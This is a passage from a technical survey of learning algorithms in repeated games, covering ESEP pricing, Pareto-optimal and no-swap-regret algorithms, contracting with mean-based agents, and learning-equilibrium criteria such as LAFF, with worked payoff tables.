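The seller learns from the signal everything that a no-regret buyer would have revealed, but too late to profit from it. If a buyer with valuation 3 reveals its valuation and the seller then raises the price from 2 to 2.9, the buyer leaves. This assumes that the buyer sends the signal its algorithm prescribes, although a buyer with valuation 3 would gain by sending the signal for valuation 1.

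### The seller's best response

The seller's choice is easiest to work out from the end. Once a buyer has accepted a price of 2, the seller earns 2 per round by keeping to it. If the seller changes the terms, it earns at most a brief gain and then nothing. When a buyer has rejected the explored price, the seller earns ε per round by delivering at that price and nothing by doing anything else. In a long game, the seller therefore delivers to every type.

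This leaves the choice of a price p to post during exploration. In the long run, it earns

p · Pr(θ ≥ p) + ε · Pr(θ < p).

For ε = 0.1, the three candidate prices compare as follows.

| Price during exploration | From buyers who accept it | From the others, at 0.1 | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The seller posts a price just below 2, so that a buyer with valuation 2 strictly prefers to buy, and earns about 1.37 per round. Buyers with valuations 1, 2 and 3 keep 0.9, 0 and 1, an average of about 0.63, and welfare is at its maximum of 2. Compared with the one-shot market, the buyer with valuation 1 gains 0.9, the other two are equally well off, and the seller earns slightly more.

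The price ε has to be positive. At a price of zero, the seller would earn nothing from a buyer with valuation 1 whether or not it delivered, and the tie-breaking problem would return. Okumura's proof in the appendix to the May 2025 version sets the price to zero, but it should use the positive price from the main text.

A positive ε also settles a less obvious tie. Suppose that valuation 1 has probability 1/2, and valuations 2 and 3 have probability 1/4 each. A price of 1, a price of 2 and the earlier lottery scheme then all earn 1. The lottery scheme offers a one-half chance of the good for 1/2 and certain delivery for 3/2, so a buyer with valuation 1 gets the good only half the time. If ε were zero, the seller could pick this lottery as a best response and lose half the trade with that buyer. With ε = 0.1, posting 2 earns 1 from the buyers who accept it and another 0.05 from the buyer who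 does not. The lottery still earns only 1, because the buyer with valuation 1 now accepts the explored terms and never asks for the low price.

The same holds for any prior. A lottery scheme earns a weighted average of what posted prices would earn, minus some of the ε payments that the higher prices would have brought in. A best-responding seller therefore prefers a single price, under which every type ends up with the good in nearly every round.

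When two prices earn nearly the same, the extra revenue from ε can also lead the seller to choose the higher one. ESEP therefore conflicts with the stronger protection in the December 2026 version, under which every type must keep at least what it would get in the one-shot market.

### Why ESEP has all three properties

Okumura proves that ESEP is consistent, partially safe and welfare efficient. Welfare efficiency follows from the seller's best response, because a buyer that accepted the explored price leaves if deliveries stop, and one that rejected it brings in ε per round only while the seller delivers. The signal also reveals a type to which the seller had given very little probability.

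To see that the algorithm is consistent, suppose the seller is stationary. Exploration gives the buyer good estimates of each action's payoff and takes up a vanishing share of the rounds. The signal adds only a fixed number of rounds. If the buyer's best action is to buy, the seller's terms stay the same apart from random variation, so the buyer almost never has reason to leave. If its best action is to opt out, it tries to buy at ε, finds that the seller has not lowered the price, and opts out for good. Since opting out was the best action, the buyer loses only what it paid during the attempt.

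Partial safety rests on the fact that the seller must choose its terms before it learns the type. To take nearly 3 from a buyer with valuation 3, the seller has to leave that buyer a payoff of at most some small amount s. Every action in the buyer's record, with average delivery x and average payment p, must then satisfy

3x − p ≤ s.

A buyer with valuation 2 sees the same record and accepts an action only if 2x − p ≥ 0. Subtracting this from the first inequality gives x ≤ s, so p ≤ 2s. The buyer therefore either accepts an action that rarely delivers and pays at most 2s, or accepts nothing and pays ε. If s is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, it pays at most 0.1, far below its valuation. A seller therefore cannot take nearly everything from both types, and the same reasoning works for any two positive valuations.

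The threat to leave keeps the terms in place after exploration. Without it, the seller could explore at a low price, read the signal, and then charge each type its valuation.

### The most that buyers can keep

In an appendix to the May 2025 version, Okumura works out an upper limit on what buyers can keep on average. The two sides together can have at most the average valuation E[θ]. A best-responding seller will not settle for less than its one-shot monopoly revenue, which it can always secure against a consistent buyer, so

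average payoff of buyers ≤ E[θ] − maxₚ p · Pr(θ ≥ p),

up to an error that vanishes as the game grows longer. In the running example, the limit is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. ESEP leaves buyers 2/3 − ε/3, which is about 0.633 for ε = 0.1 and 0.663 for ε = 0.01. By making ε small, the buyer can get as close to the limit as it likes.

The limit depends on the buyer being consistent. The buyer that refuses to pay more than 0.1 keeps 1.9 on average, nearly three times the limit. A seller that posts 2 in every round does not earn its monopoly revenue from this buyer, because the buyer leaves at once, even when its valuation is 3. A consistent buyer cannot do this, because the seller could be stationary and the buyer must do well in a fixed environment. This requirement guarantees the seller its monopoly revenue.

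The same limit holds in a one-shot market where the seller can charge each segment its own price. Consumers can get at most total surplus minus monopoly revenue, because the seller can always ignore its information and charge everyone the same price (Bergemann et al., 2015).

The two-group sorting described earlier for the running example comes from their general construction. It puts all consumers with the lowest valuation into a first segment, along with the same share of consumers at each higher valuation. The share is just large enough to make the seller indifferent between the lowest price and the monopoly price. The procedure repeats for the remaining consumers, starting with the next-lowest valuation, until it reaches the monopoly price. In the example, the share is one half, and a single repetition completes the sorting.

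In another construction, the seller is indifferent among all the valuations present in a segment. For the running example, it gives three segments.

| Segment | Share of all buyers | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Valuation 3 | Prices that earn the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The three middle columns show how the buyers in each segment are split among the valuations. In segment A, for instance, a price of 1 sells to everyone, a price of 2 to half the buyers and a price of 3 to a third of them, so the average revenue per buyer in the segment is 1 at each price.

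The seller earns 4/3 overall whichever of these prices it charges. If it charges the lowest in each segment, everyone buys and buyers keep 2/3. If it charges 2 everywhere, they keep 1/3. If it charges the highest, they keep nothing, and welfare falls to 4/3. Buyers can therefore get anything from their best outcome to their worst with the same information, depending on how the seller breaks ties. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) points out that Bergemann and colleagues assume the seller chooses the lowest price.

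That assumption is easier to defend than the one about the seller that collects 4 without delivering, because a small change to the segments removes the need for it. Suppose the first group in the two-group sorting contains 49% of buyers with valuations 2 and 3 instead of 50%. The seller earns 0.66 from that group by charging 1 and about 0.653 by charging 2, so it strictly prefers the lower price. It earns 1.34 overall, and buyers keep 0.66. Buyers give up less than 0.01 per round to make the seller's preference strict, much as they give up a little through ε under ESEP.

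The mistake that Kuwahara found also involves ties. Bergemann and colleagues had claimed that any segmentation in which the seller charges random prices has a counterpart with one fixed price per segment. A profit-maximising seller randomises only among prices that earn the same profit, so such segmentations arise only where there are ties. Kuwahara gives counterexamples under the original definition of a segmentation and proposes a different definition to repair the claim.

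ESEP gives buyers the same total as the best segmentation but distributes it differently. A buyer with valuation 1 gets nothing in any segmented market, because a seller never gains by charging less than the lowest valuation in a segment and so never charges anyone less than 1. Under ESEP, the same buyer keeps 0.9, because its algorithm rejects even a price of 0.5, at which the buyer would do better to buy than to leave. In the example of Bergemann and colleagues with five equally likely valuations, the monopoly price is 3. ESEP with a tiny ε would give buyers with valuations 1 to 5 about 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2. The average is 6/5, which equals the total surplus of 3 minus the monopoly revenue of 9/5.

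Whoever divides a market into segments has to know how common each valuation is, but the buyer using ESEP does not need to know the seller's prior. This is because the seller chooses the monopoly price for that prior during exploration, and the signal then brings in the types that this price excludes.

### A seller that has to know the code

Okumura cautions that ESEP is practical only if the seller understands the code. In the formal model this is part of knowing the algorithm, but a real platform might fail to recognise a few odd bids as a signal. In the running example, a seller that ignored the signal would keep charging just under 2. Buyers with valuations 2 and 3 would keep buying, and a buyer with valuation 1 would leave. The seller would earn 4/3, buyers would keep 1/3 on average and welfare would fall to 5/3, as in the one-shot market. Consistency and partial safety would still hold,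 since neither depends on how the seller interprets the signal.

A simpler code would only partly help. A seller that recognised a buyer with valuation 1 would still need to know which price keeps that buyer in the market. If it tried 0.5 first, it would lose the buyer for the rest of the game, although both sides would have gained from trading at that price.

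## The case for the learner's own payoff across unknown opponents

A firm that uses a learning algorithm may want it to earn as much as possible, without valuing welfare or safety for their own sake. Such a firm cares about the opponent's gains only because an opponent that gains from an arrangement has a reason to keep to it. On this view, one should judge an algorithm by what it earns its user against each payoff function the opponent might have.

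*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* makes this comparison for a learner that knows only its own payoffs. The opponent best-responds and breaks ties in the learner's favor.

A Prisoner's Dilemma shows what is at stake. Each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Learner defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

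In any single round, defecting earns the learner 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 more if the opponent defects. A learner that always defects therefore has no swap regret and never earns less than its security value of zero. A self-interested opponent with the payoffs in the table responds by defecting too. Both then earn zero, although mutual cooperation would have earned them a combined 4 per round.

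### What an algorithm offers its opponent

Average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs, not on the order. An outcome is a list of these frequencies. The menu of an algorithm is the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it, together with all mixtures of them. Once the learner commits to an algorithm, the opponent picks the outcome it likes best from this menu.

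If the learner always defects, the opponent can choose only how often to cooperate, so the menu consists of mutual defection, the outcome in which only the opponent cooperates, and mixtures of the two. If the learner instead uses a grim trigger, cooperating until the opponent first defects and defecting from then on, the menu also includes mutual cooperation. It still doesn't include the outcome in which only the learner cooperates, because the opponent can bring that about for just one round.

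*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms* proves that a closed convex set of outcomes is a menu exactly when, for every mixed action x of the opponent, it contains an outcome in which the opponent plays x and the learner independently plays some mixed action y. For example, a menu cannot consist of mutual cooperation alone, because an opponent that always defects will end up with some other outcome.

The test is necessary because the opponent can repeat x. The proof that it is sufficient uses Blackwell's approachability theorem. If the learner could answer every x with an outcome in the set, then by the theorem it can also steer the average outcome into the set without knowing in advance what the opponent will do. This gives an algorithm whose menu lies inside the set but may be too small. To offer the rest, the learner lets the opponent name an outcome through its actions in a short opening phase. Both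 then follow a schedule that leads to that outcome, and if the opponent departs from it, the learner reverts to the first algorithm. The opponent sends the signal here, unlike in Okumura's ESEP, where the learner sends it.

### Always defecting is hard to improve on

One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent payoff function and more against at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

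No algorithm dominates always defecting, even though always defecting earns nothing from an opponent that would have returned cooperation. The argument below is worked out for this game only and is not a quoted theorem.

Suppose that some opponent can induce a rival algorithm to cooperate in a share q of the rounds in the long run, with q above zero. Now take a well-disposed opponent, which earns 1 whenever the learner cooperates, plus a small bonus δ, below q, whenever it cooperates itself. Against a learner that always defects, only the bonus is available, so this opponent cooperates unconditionally and the learner earns 4. Against the rival, the opponent can earn at least q by inducing cooperation. At most δ of its earnings can come from the bonus, so when it best-responds the rival must cooperate in at least a share q − δ of the rounds. The learner earns at most 2 in those rounds and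 at most 4 in the others, so its average is at most

4 − 2(q − δ) < 4.

The rival therefore earns less against this opponent than always defecting does. If no opponent can get the rival to cooperate a positive share of the time, the rival defects in almost every round and earns the same as always defecting against everyone. The rival does not dominate always defecting in either case.

Other algorithms are just as hard to improve on. One such learner cooperates in every third round and defects in the other two, as long as the opponent always cooperates. Once the opponent defects, the learner defects for good. The self-interested opponent earns (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0 by always cooperating, the same as by defecting. If the learner cooperated slightly more often, this opponent would do strictly better by cooperating. Suppose a cautious opponent has the same payoffs, except that it loses 5 instead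 of 1 when it alone cooperates. The learner's average payoffs are then as follows.

| Learner's algorithm | Self-interested opponent | Cautious opponent | Well-disposed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate one round in three | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the three menus dominates another, and a lemma in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms* implies that no other menu dominates them either. The lemma applies to two different menus that both contain the learner's best possible outcome. The second cannot dominate the first if it contains an outcome the first lacks, or if the two have the same worst outcomes for the learner. A menu that dominated one of the three would therefore have to be a subset of it. That subset would still need an outcome for an opponent that always defects, and the only such outcome in any of the three is mutual defection,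 which is also the learner's worst. The subset would then have the same worst outcome as the original menu, so it could not dominate it.

Against the self-interested opponent, these undominated algorithms produce welfare of 0, 3.33 and 4. The algorithm that earns the learner the most produces 3.33, all of which goes to the learner. This is below the maximum of 4 because a round in which only the opponent cooperates produces 3. We can therefore infer very little about an algorithm's welfare from its Pareto-optimality. Pareto-optimality also gives the well-disposed opponent the same standing as the self-interested one, however rare well-disposed opponents may be. Someone who expects to meet mostly self-interested opponents has a good reason not to always defect, but needs to assign probabilities to the opponents to express that reason.

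### No swap regret as a default

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms* proves that every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal in any two-player game with finitely many actions, apart from some degenerate cases. These algorithms all have the same menu, which consists of the outcomes in which the opponent repeats one mixed action and the learner best-responds to it, along with mixtures of those outcomes. Grouping the rounds by the learner's action, as in the argument for the Stackelberg cap, shows that no other outcomes are possible. An opponent facing any no-regret learner can bring about each of these best-response outcomes by repeating the corresponding mixed action, adjusted slightly where the learner would be indifferent. The shared menu is therefore the smallest a no-regret algorithm can have.

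The learner's choice of no-swap-regret algorithm makes no difference to either side in the long run, except in degenerate cases. For example, the learner might have two actions that always give it the same payoff. Two algorithms could then differ in which of these actions they play, and this might affect the opponent's payoff.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, extend these results to games with private information and games in which players move several times. They define a measure called profile swap regret and show that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value. Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret to the order of √T, even though computing it for a given record of play is NP-hard. In their games with private information, they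 average each round's payoffs over types, which suits a buyer whose valuation changes from round to round, whereas Okumura's seller profits from inferring a valuation that stays fixed.

The default is weaker when several learners face one strategic player, as when sellers use pricing algorithms on a platform whose owner sets the rules. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strategic player may then gain by varying its play over time, even if every learner has no swap regret. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this when all the learners adopt them, without any shared source of randomness. However, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that they cannot in general avoid an equally hard computation if they also need to have no regret.

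Some of the most common no-regret algorithms are not Pareto-optimal. One is multiplicative weights, which works like EXP3 but is given the payoff that every action would have earned. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms* proves this by considering the learner's worst outcomes. All no-regret menus have the same lowest payoff for the learner, the security value, but some contain more outcomes with that payoff than others. Suppose a menu has finitely many corners, and one of them gives the learner this lowest payoff but lies outside the no-swap-regret menu. The learner can remove that corner. Opponents that would have picked it must then pick another outcome, and no other is worse for the learner.

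In one game with such an outcome, the learner is an agent that chooses how hard to work, and the opponent chooses whether to pay for success.

| Learner's payoff | Opponent pays nothing | Opponent pays 1 for success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full effort | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the opponent pays two thirds of the time during the first half of the game and never in the second. Under multiplicative weights, the learner makes full effort in the first half and some effort in the second, and averages zero. It would have gained 1/12 per round if it had made no effort in the rounds where it made some effort, so the outcome has swap regret. An algorithm that no longer allows such outcomes dominates multiplicative weights. In many cases the dominating algorithm still has swap regret, because it keeps other outcomes with swap regret that are good for the learner.

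### When both sides gain from manipulation

This game comes from *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024). A principal pays an agent a share of a project's reward. Payments cannot be negative, and the principal cannot observe the agent's effort. The agent uses a mean-based algorithm, such as EXP3, and the principal knows how long the game will last. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, with contracts of this kind, the principal can do no better than to offer one share for part of the game and then pay nothing. After payments stop, the agent keeps working for a while because of its record of past earnings, but with less and less effort.

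In the three-action game, success is worth 1 to the principal. Full effort always succeeds, and some effort succeeds half the time. The best fixed contracts pay the agent 1/3 or 2/3 of the reward, and both earn the principal 1/3 per round. If the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for half the game and nothing afterwards, it earns 5/12 per round on average and the agent ends up with nothing. Welfare is then also 5/12, which is less than the 1/2 produced by the fixed contract at 2/3 but more than the 1/3 produced by the one at 1/3. The principal receives all of the gain over the 1/3 contract.

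In other games, the agent gains too. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a family in which each further level of effort doubles the expected reward and costs nearly as much as it adds. With ten levels, expected rewards run from 2 to 1,024 and costs from 0 to 1,017.5, and the highest level produces the most welfare, 6.5. The principal's best fixed contract pays nothing, so the agent makes the least effort. Against a mean-based agent, the principal does better by paying just over 1,023/1,024 of the reward for about 88% of the game, then nothing. The payoffs per round are as follows.

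| | Principal | Agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed contract | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Best contract that stops paying | 4.12 | 2 | 6.12 |

(The proof by Guruganesh and colleagues uses as its benchmark a fixed contract that earns the principal about 1, but paying nothing earns it 2 in this game.)

An agent with no swap regret would end up in the first row, because the principal could not gain by changing the contract over time. The mean-based agent is better off because the principal must pay it generously before it will work for nothing. It earns 5.5 per round while the contract lasts, then gives back more than half of its accumulated gains. By the general theorem, the improvement with n actions can be of order n for welfare and of order log n for the agent's payoff, so the principal takes most of the gain in large games. The effect persists under small changes to the payoffs.

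The advantage that the principal can guarantee over the best fixed contract depends heavily on what it knows about the horizon. If it knows only that the game will last between some minimum number of rounds and γ times that number, the advantage it can guarantee across the whole range shrinks towards zero as γ grows, though it stays positive for any given γ. The agent's own gain depends on the game. A mean-based buyer in the auctions of Braverman and colleagues ends up with nothing, so a learner that makes itself manipulable takes a risk on what kind of opponent it will meet.

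### Choosing an algorithm when the odds are known

A learner that can put probabilities on its possible opponents can calculate instead of gambling. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, assume that the opponent has one of k payoff functions, or types, and that type i has a known probability αᵢ. They first look for the best algorithm with no regret. The task is to choose an outcome φᵢ for each type so as to maximise the learner's expected payoff,

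Σᵢ αᵢ · u_L(φᵢ),

where u_L is the learner's payoff, under three conditions:

- the learner has no regret in any φᵢ;
- each type likes its own outcome at least as much as any other type's;
- each type earns at least its Stackelberg value.

The last condition is there because an opponent can always secure its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. All the conditions are linear, so solving the problem takes time polynomial in the number of actions and types. The resulting algorithm lets the opponent name one of the outcomes and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from that outcome.

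Even with a single known type, the solution can be much better than the default. In the following game, each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B | 7.01, 0 | 2.01, 1 |
| C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

A learner with no swap regret almost never plays C, because B always earns it more. The opponent therefore plays S, the learner answers with A, and they earn 3 and 1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues instead propose playing C and R in half the rounds and A and S in the other half, which earns the players an average of 5 and 2. The learner has no regret, since always playing B would have earned it only 4.51. It does have a little swap regret, because B would have earned it 0.01 more in each round when it played C. Their example can be extended by playing C and R in 99% of the rounds, which raises the averages to 6.96 and 2.98, more than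 double the original 3 and 1. The learner still gives up 0.01 in each round when it plays C, but always playing B would also have earned it exactly 6.96, so it still has no regret.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better by at least 1 in every round, so a no-regret learner must almost always defect, whatever its prior. To earn anything from a self-interested opponent, a learner has to give up the no-regret condition.

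Suppose the learner does so, and knows that the opponent is either self-interested or cautious. It offers to cooperate in a share s of the rounds as long as the opponent always cooperates. If the opponent accepts, the learner earns 4 − 2s. The self-interested type accepts if s is at least 1/3, and the cautious type if s is at least 5/7. Offering 5/7 earns the learner 2.57 from either type, while offering 1/3 earns it 3.33 from the self-interested type and nothing from the cautious one. The less generous offer is better if the probability of the self-interested type exceeds 27/35, or about 77%. Like the monopolist in the running example, the learner then gets better terms from most opponents but loses all the gains from cooperation with the rest.

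Finding the best algorithm of any kind is much harder in general. With m actions for the learner and n for the opponent, the method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues comes within ε of the optimum in time

(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k)),

which is practical only if the game is small or there are few types. The difficulty lies in the fallback. Without the no-regret condition, the learner can threaten something harsher than a no-swap-regret algorithm, but a single threat has to hold every type to no more than the payoff assigned to it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a threat exists is NP-hard. This doesn't prove that the best algorithm itself is hard to find, but a fast method would have to avoid checking candidates in this way.

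A learner that wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type can start with the highest conceivable target for its own payoff. For each type, it finds the outcome that type likes best among those that meet the target, then tries to limit the type's payoff to what that outcome would give it. If at some point no action lets the learner maintain these limits, the target was unattainable, so the learner lowers it slightly and starts again. It ends up within any chosen margin of the best worst-case payoff. The learner never has to compute that payoff because the opponent has to show that a target is too high. An opponent with limited computing power may fail to do so and have to accept worse terms.

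With the two types in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this objective leads the learner to cooperate in 5/7 of the rounds whatever the probabilities, so neither type drops out. It is an open question whether a similar method exists for the expected payoff.

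## Efficiency with learners of the same kind, safety against the others

In an older line of work in multi-agent learning, the learner should reach good outcomes with suitable partners, above all copies of itself, and protect its security value against everyone else, rather than try to get the best out of every opponent. A Stag Hunt with payoffs from *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) shows why the two aims differ. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the partner's.

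| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays Stag | 100, 100 | −125, 75 |
| Learner plays Hare | 75, −125 | 50, 50 |

Hare guarantees the learner at least 50, its security value. Two learners that optimize only for this guarantee both play Hare and achieve half the possible welfare.

### Three criteria for three kinds of partner

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two-player games in which both sides know the payoffs and see each other's actions. The designer first chooses a target class of opponents. For any small ε and δ, there must then be a number of rounds T₀ such that in every longer game, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average payoff is at least

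- V_BR − ε against an opponent in the target class, where V_BR is what a best response to that opponent's actual strategy would earn (targeted optimality);
- V_self − ε against a copy of itself, where V_self is the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium Pareto-dominates (compatibility);
- V_sec − ε against any opponent, where V_sec is the security value (safety).

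A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. T₀ may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs.

In the Stag Hunt, compatibility requires a payoff of 100, which both players get when they play Stag. Mutual Hare is also an equilibrium, but it gives both players less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compatibility requires nothing beyond safety, because the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection. Two copies of an algorithm can therefore meet all three criteria and still get none of the gains from cooperation.

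This kind of safety is also weaker than partial safety. A buyer with no external regret has it, yet Okumura's seller takes nearly all of the buyer's valuation.

### Testing the partner and switching

Powers and Shoham give an algorithm that meets the criteria when the target class is stationary opponents. It starts by leading, which means playing the fixed strategy that would earn it the most if its partner best-responded. In the Stag Hunt that strategy is Stag, so two copies earn 100 each from the first round.

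Leading can also go wrong between copies, as in the game of Chicken.

| | Partner dares | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| Learner dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Learner yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Both copies begin by daring and earn nothing. A learner that earns less than it should by leading therefore switches, at a random time, to a best response to its partner's past play. Because the timing is random, one copy will probably yield before the other, after which they earn 4 and 1.

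At the end of the test period, the learner compares the partner's early and recent play. If they look alike, it treats the partner as stationary and best-responds for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it keeps leading if leading has worked well, and best-responds to recent play if it hasn't. Whenever its average payoff drops noticeably below the security value, it plays its safest strategy for a while. The required game length T₀ is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of payoffs, so halving ε makes the required game eight times longer.

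In a tournament of 200,000-round games drawn from a large test suite, this algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself, and came a close second in self-play. But it always yielded to an opponent that led and never changed its strategy. In Chicken, such an opponent dares in every round and gets 4, while the learner gets 1. Targeted optimality requires the learner to yield here, because an opponent that always dares is stationary and yielding is the best response. An adaptive opponent who knows the algorithm can exploit this.

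In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) extend the approach to a larger target class, opponents that remember a bounded number of rounds. One of these is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last action. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, always cooperating with Tit-for-Tat earns 2 per round and always defecting earns almost nothing, but a no-regret learner still defects.

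But the class cannot contain every opponent. The learner can tell an unconditional cooperator from a grim trigger only by defecting, and one defection against a grim trigger ends cooperation for good. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves a related limit. In some games with three or more actions per player, every learner has some adaptive partner against which it earns less than the best strategy from a fixed finite list.

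### Algorithms that are best responses to each other

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. The players do not know the payoffs at the start. Two algorithms form an efficient learning equilibrium if they meet two conditions in every game of a given class. When both players follow their algorithms, each must earn within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Neither player may gain more than ε by departing from its algorithm, except with probability δ. Both conditions must hold after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions.

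Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such equilibria exist if each player sees both actions and both payoffs after every round. With k actions each, the players try all k² pairs of actions, compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one player departs from this plan, the other tries to minimise that player's payoff.

The punisher may not yet know the whole game, so it assumes that every untried pair of actions gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff. It plays the strategy that would minimize the deviator's payoff if this were true. Either the deviator does as badly as the real game allows, or play soon reaches an untried pair and the punisher learns its payoffs. There are only k² pairs, so the deviator cannot avoid punishment this way for long.

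A second version requires the players' total payoff to come within ε of its maximum, and allows payments between them. Suppose one of player 2's actions gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −8, and both get zero otherwise. If player 1 pays 9 each time, both gain 1. In general, the payment should leave each player with its security value plus half the surplus, which is the total payoff of the efficient outcome minus the sum of the two security values. (The proof sketch by Brafman and Tennenholtz instead sets the payment itself at half the surplus. Here that is 1, which would leave player 2 with −7.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players need no payments, because the threat of punishment alone sustains cooperation.

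In Okumura's model, unlike in a learning equilibrium, the buyer commits to an algorithm first and only the seller has to best-respond, so the buyer may still have profitable deviations. Under ESEP, for example, a buyer with valuation 3 would gain by sending the signal for valuation 1. ESEP works because the buyer has committed to it, and it could not be the buyer's algorithm in a learning equilibrium.

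A learning equilibrium may leave a player unprotected against an opponent that deviates anyway. In Chicken, the player punishes a deviator by daring, which minimises the deviator's payoff. If the deviator also dares in every round, the punisher earns zero for the rest of the game, less than its security value of 1. An adaptive opponent that foresees the punishment and cares about its own payoff would not deviate, but a faulty or stubborn one might.

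Common learning rules are not best responses to themselves. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) calls an algorithm c-rational if switching to another algorithm can multiply a player's payoff by at most c. The paper proves that neither fictitious play, which best-responds to how often the opponent has played each action, nor regret matching, a standard no-regret rule, is c-rational for any c. Its repaired versions of both switch to punishment once they detect a deviation.

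*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) defines a form of regret that accounts for how all players react to the history of play. When all players can keep this regret low, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria, in which carrying out a threat is always in a player's interest. In experiments, minimizing this regret led to more cooperative play in games such as the Stag Hunt.

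### Where learning equilibria fail to exist

Suppose each player sees the other's actions but not the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz give two games that player 1 cannot tell apart.

| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoffs are the same in both games. The only equilibrium is Bottom and Right in the first game, and Top and Left in the second. A learning equilibrium would have to reach each game's equilibrium. But in the second game, player 2 can behave exactly as it would in the first, which leads player 1 to play Bottom. This raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10, but lowers player 1's from 6 to 1 and welfare from 15 to 11. So no pair of algorithms can be an efficient learning equilibrium for both games.

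Player 1 sees all of player 2's actions but cannot punish them, because the same actions would be honest in the other game. The seller in the trading model has a similar problem with a buyer whose valuation is 3 but who behaves like a buyer whose valuation is 1.

### A learner that punishes bullies

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) addresses the weakness of Powers and Shoham's algorithm in Chicken. It introduces LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), an algorithm with a different target for each kind of opponent.

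| Opponent | What LAFF's average payoff should approach |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule with bounded memory | The best-response payoff, provided it meets a fairness threshold |
| Learns to best-respond and accepts any terms | The learner's best enforceable terms |
| Learns to best-respond but insists on fairness | The learner's share of a fair split |
| Unpredictable | The security value, unless the opponent gets too much |

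Terms are enforceable if the opponent would lose more from a limited period of punishment than it would gain by breaking them. The fair split maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, the players reach it by taking turns at daring, which earns each 2.5.

LAFF tries strategies in descending order of potential payoff. It moves to the next one when its average payoff falls short of the current target by more than chance and learning time would explain. If its payoff drops below the fairness threshold while it is following the opponent's lead, it switches to playing its half of the fair split.

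Suppose the opponent in Chicken always dares. If the learner yields, it gets 1 and the opponent gets 4. LAFF, with the fair split as its threshold, still dares in half the rounds, so the opponent averages 2, less than the 2.5 it would have earned by taking turns. LAFF averages 0.5, half its security value. The theorem's regret guarantee excludes such opponents.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's total regret against the remaining opponents is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. An opponent that tries to exploit LAFF cannot earn more than its fair share in the long run if an enforceable fair split exists. The guarantee covers opponents that bully by following a fixed rule, but not every strategy an adaptive opponent could devise.

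In experiments on 11 games with payoffs between 0 and 1, over 200,000 rounds, two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74. Bully, an uncompromising leader, earned up to 0.91 against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learner, but only 0.61 against LAFF. Among the eight algorithms compared, LAFF was a best response to itself. Bully and Q-learning were also best responses to each other, so two designers who both hoped to lead might both choose Bully and earn less than 0.5 each. In three games, LAFF's regret kept growing in proportion to time against some of its target opponents, possibly because the switching tests are hard to tune.

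### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

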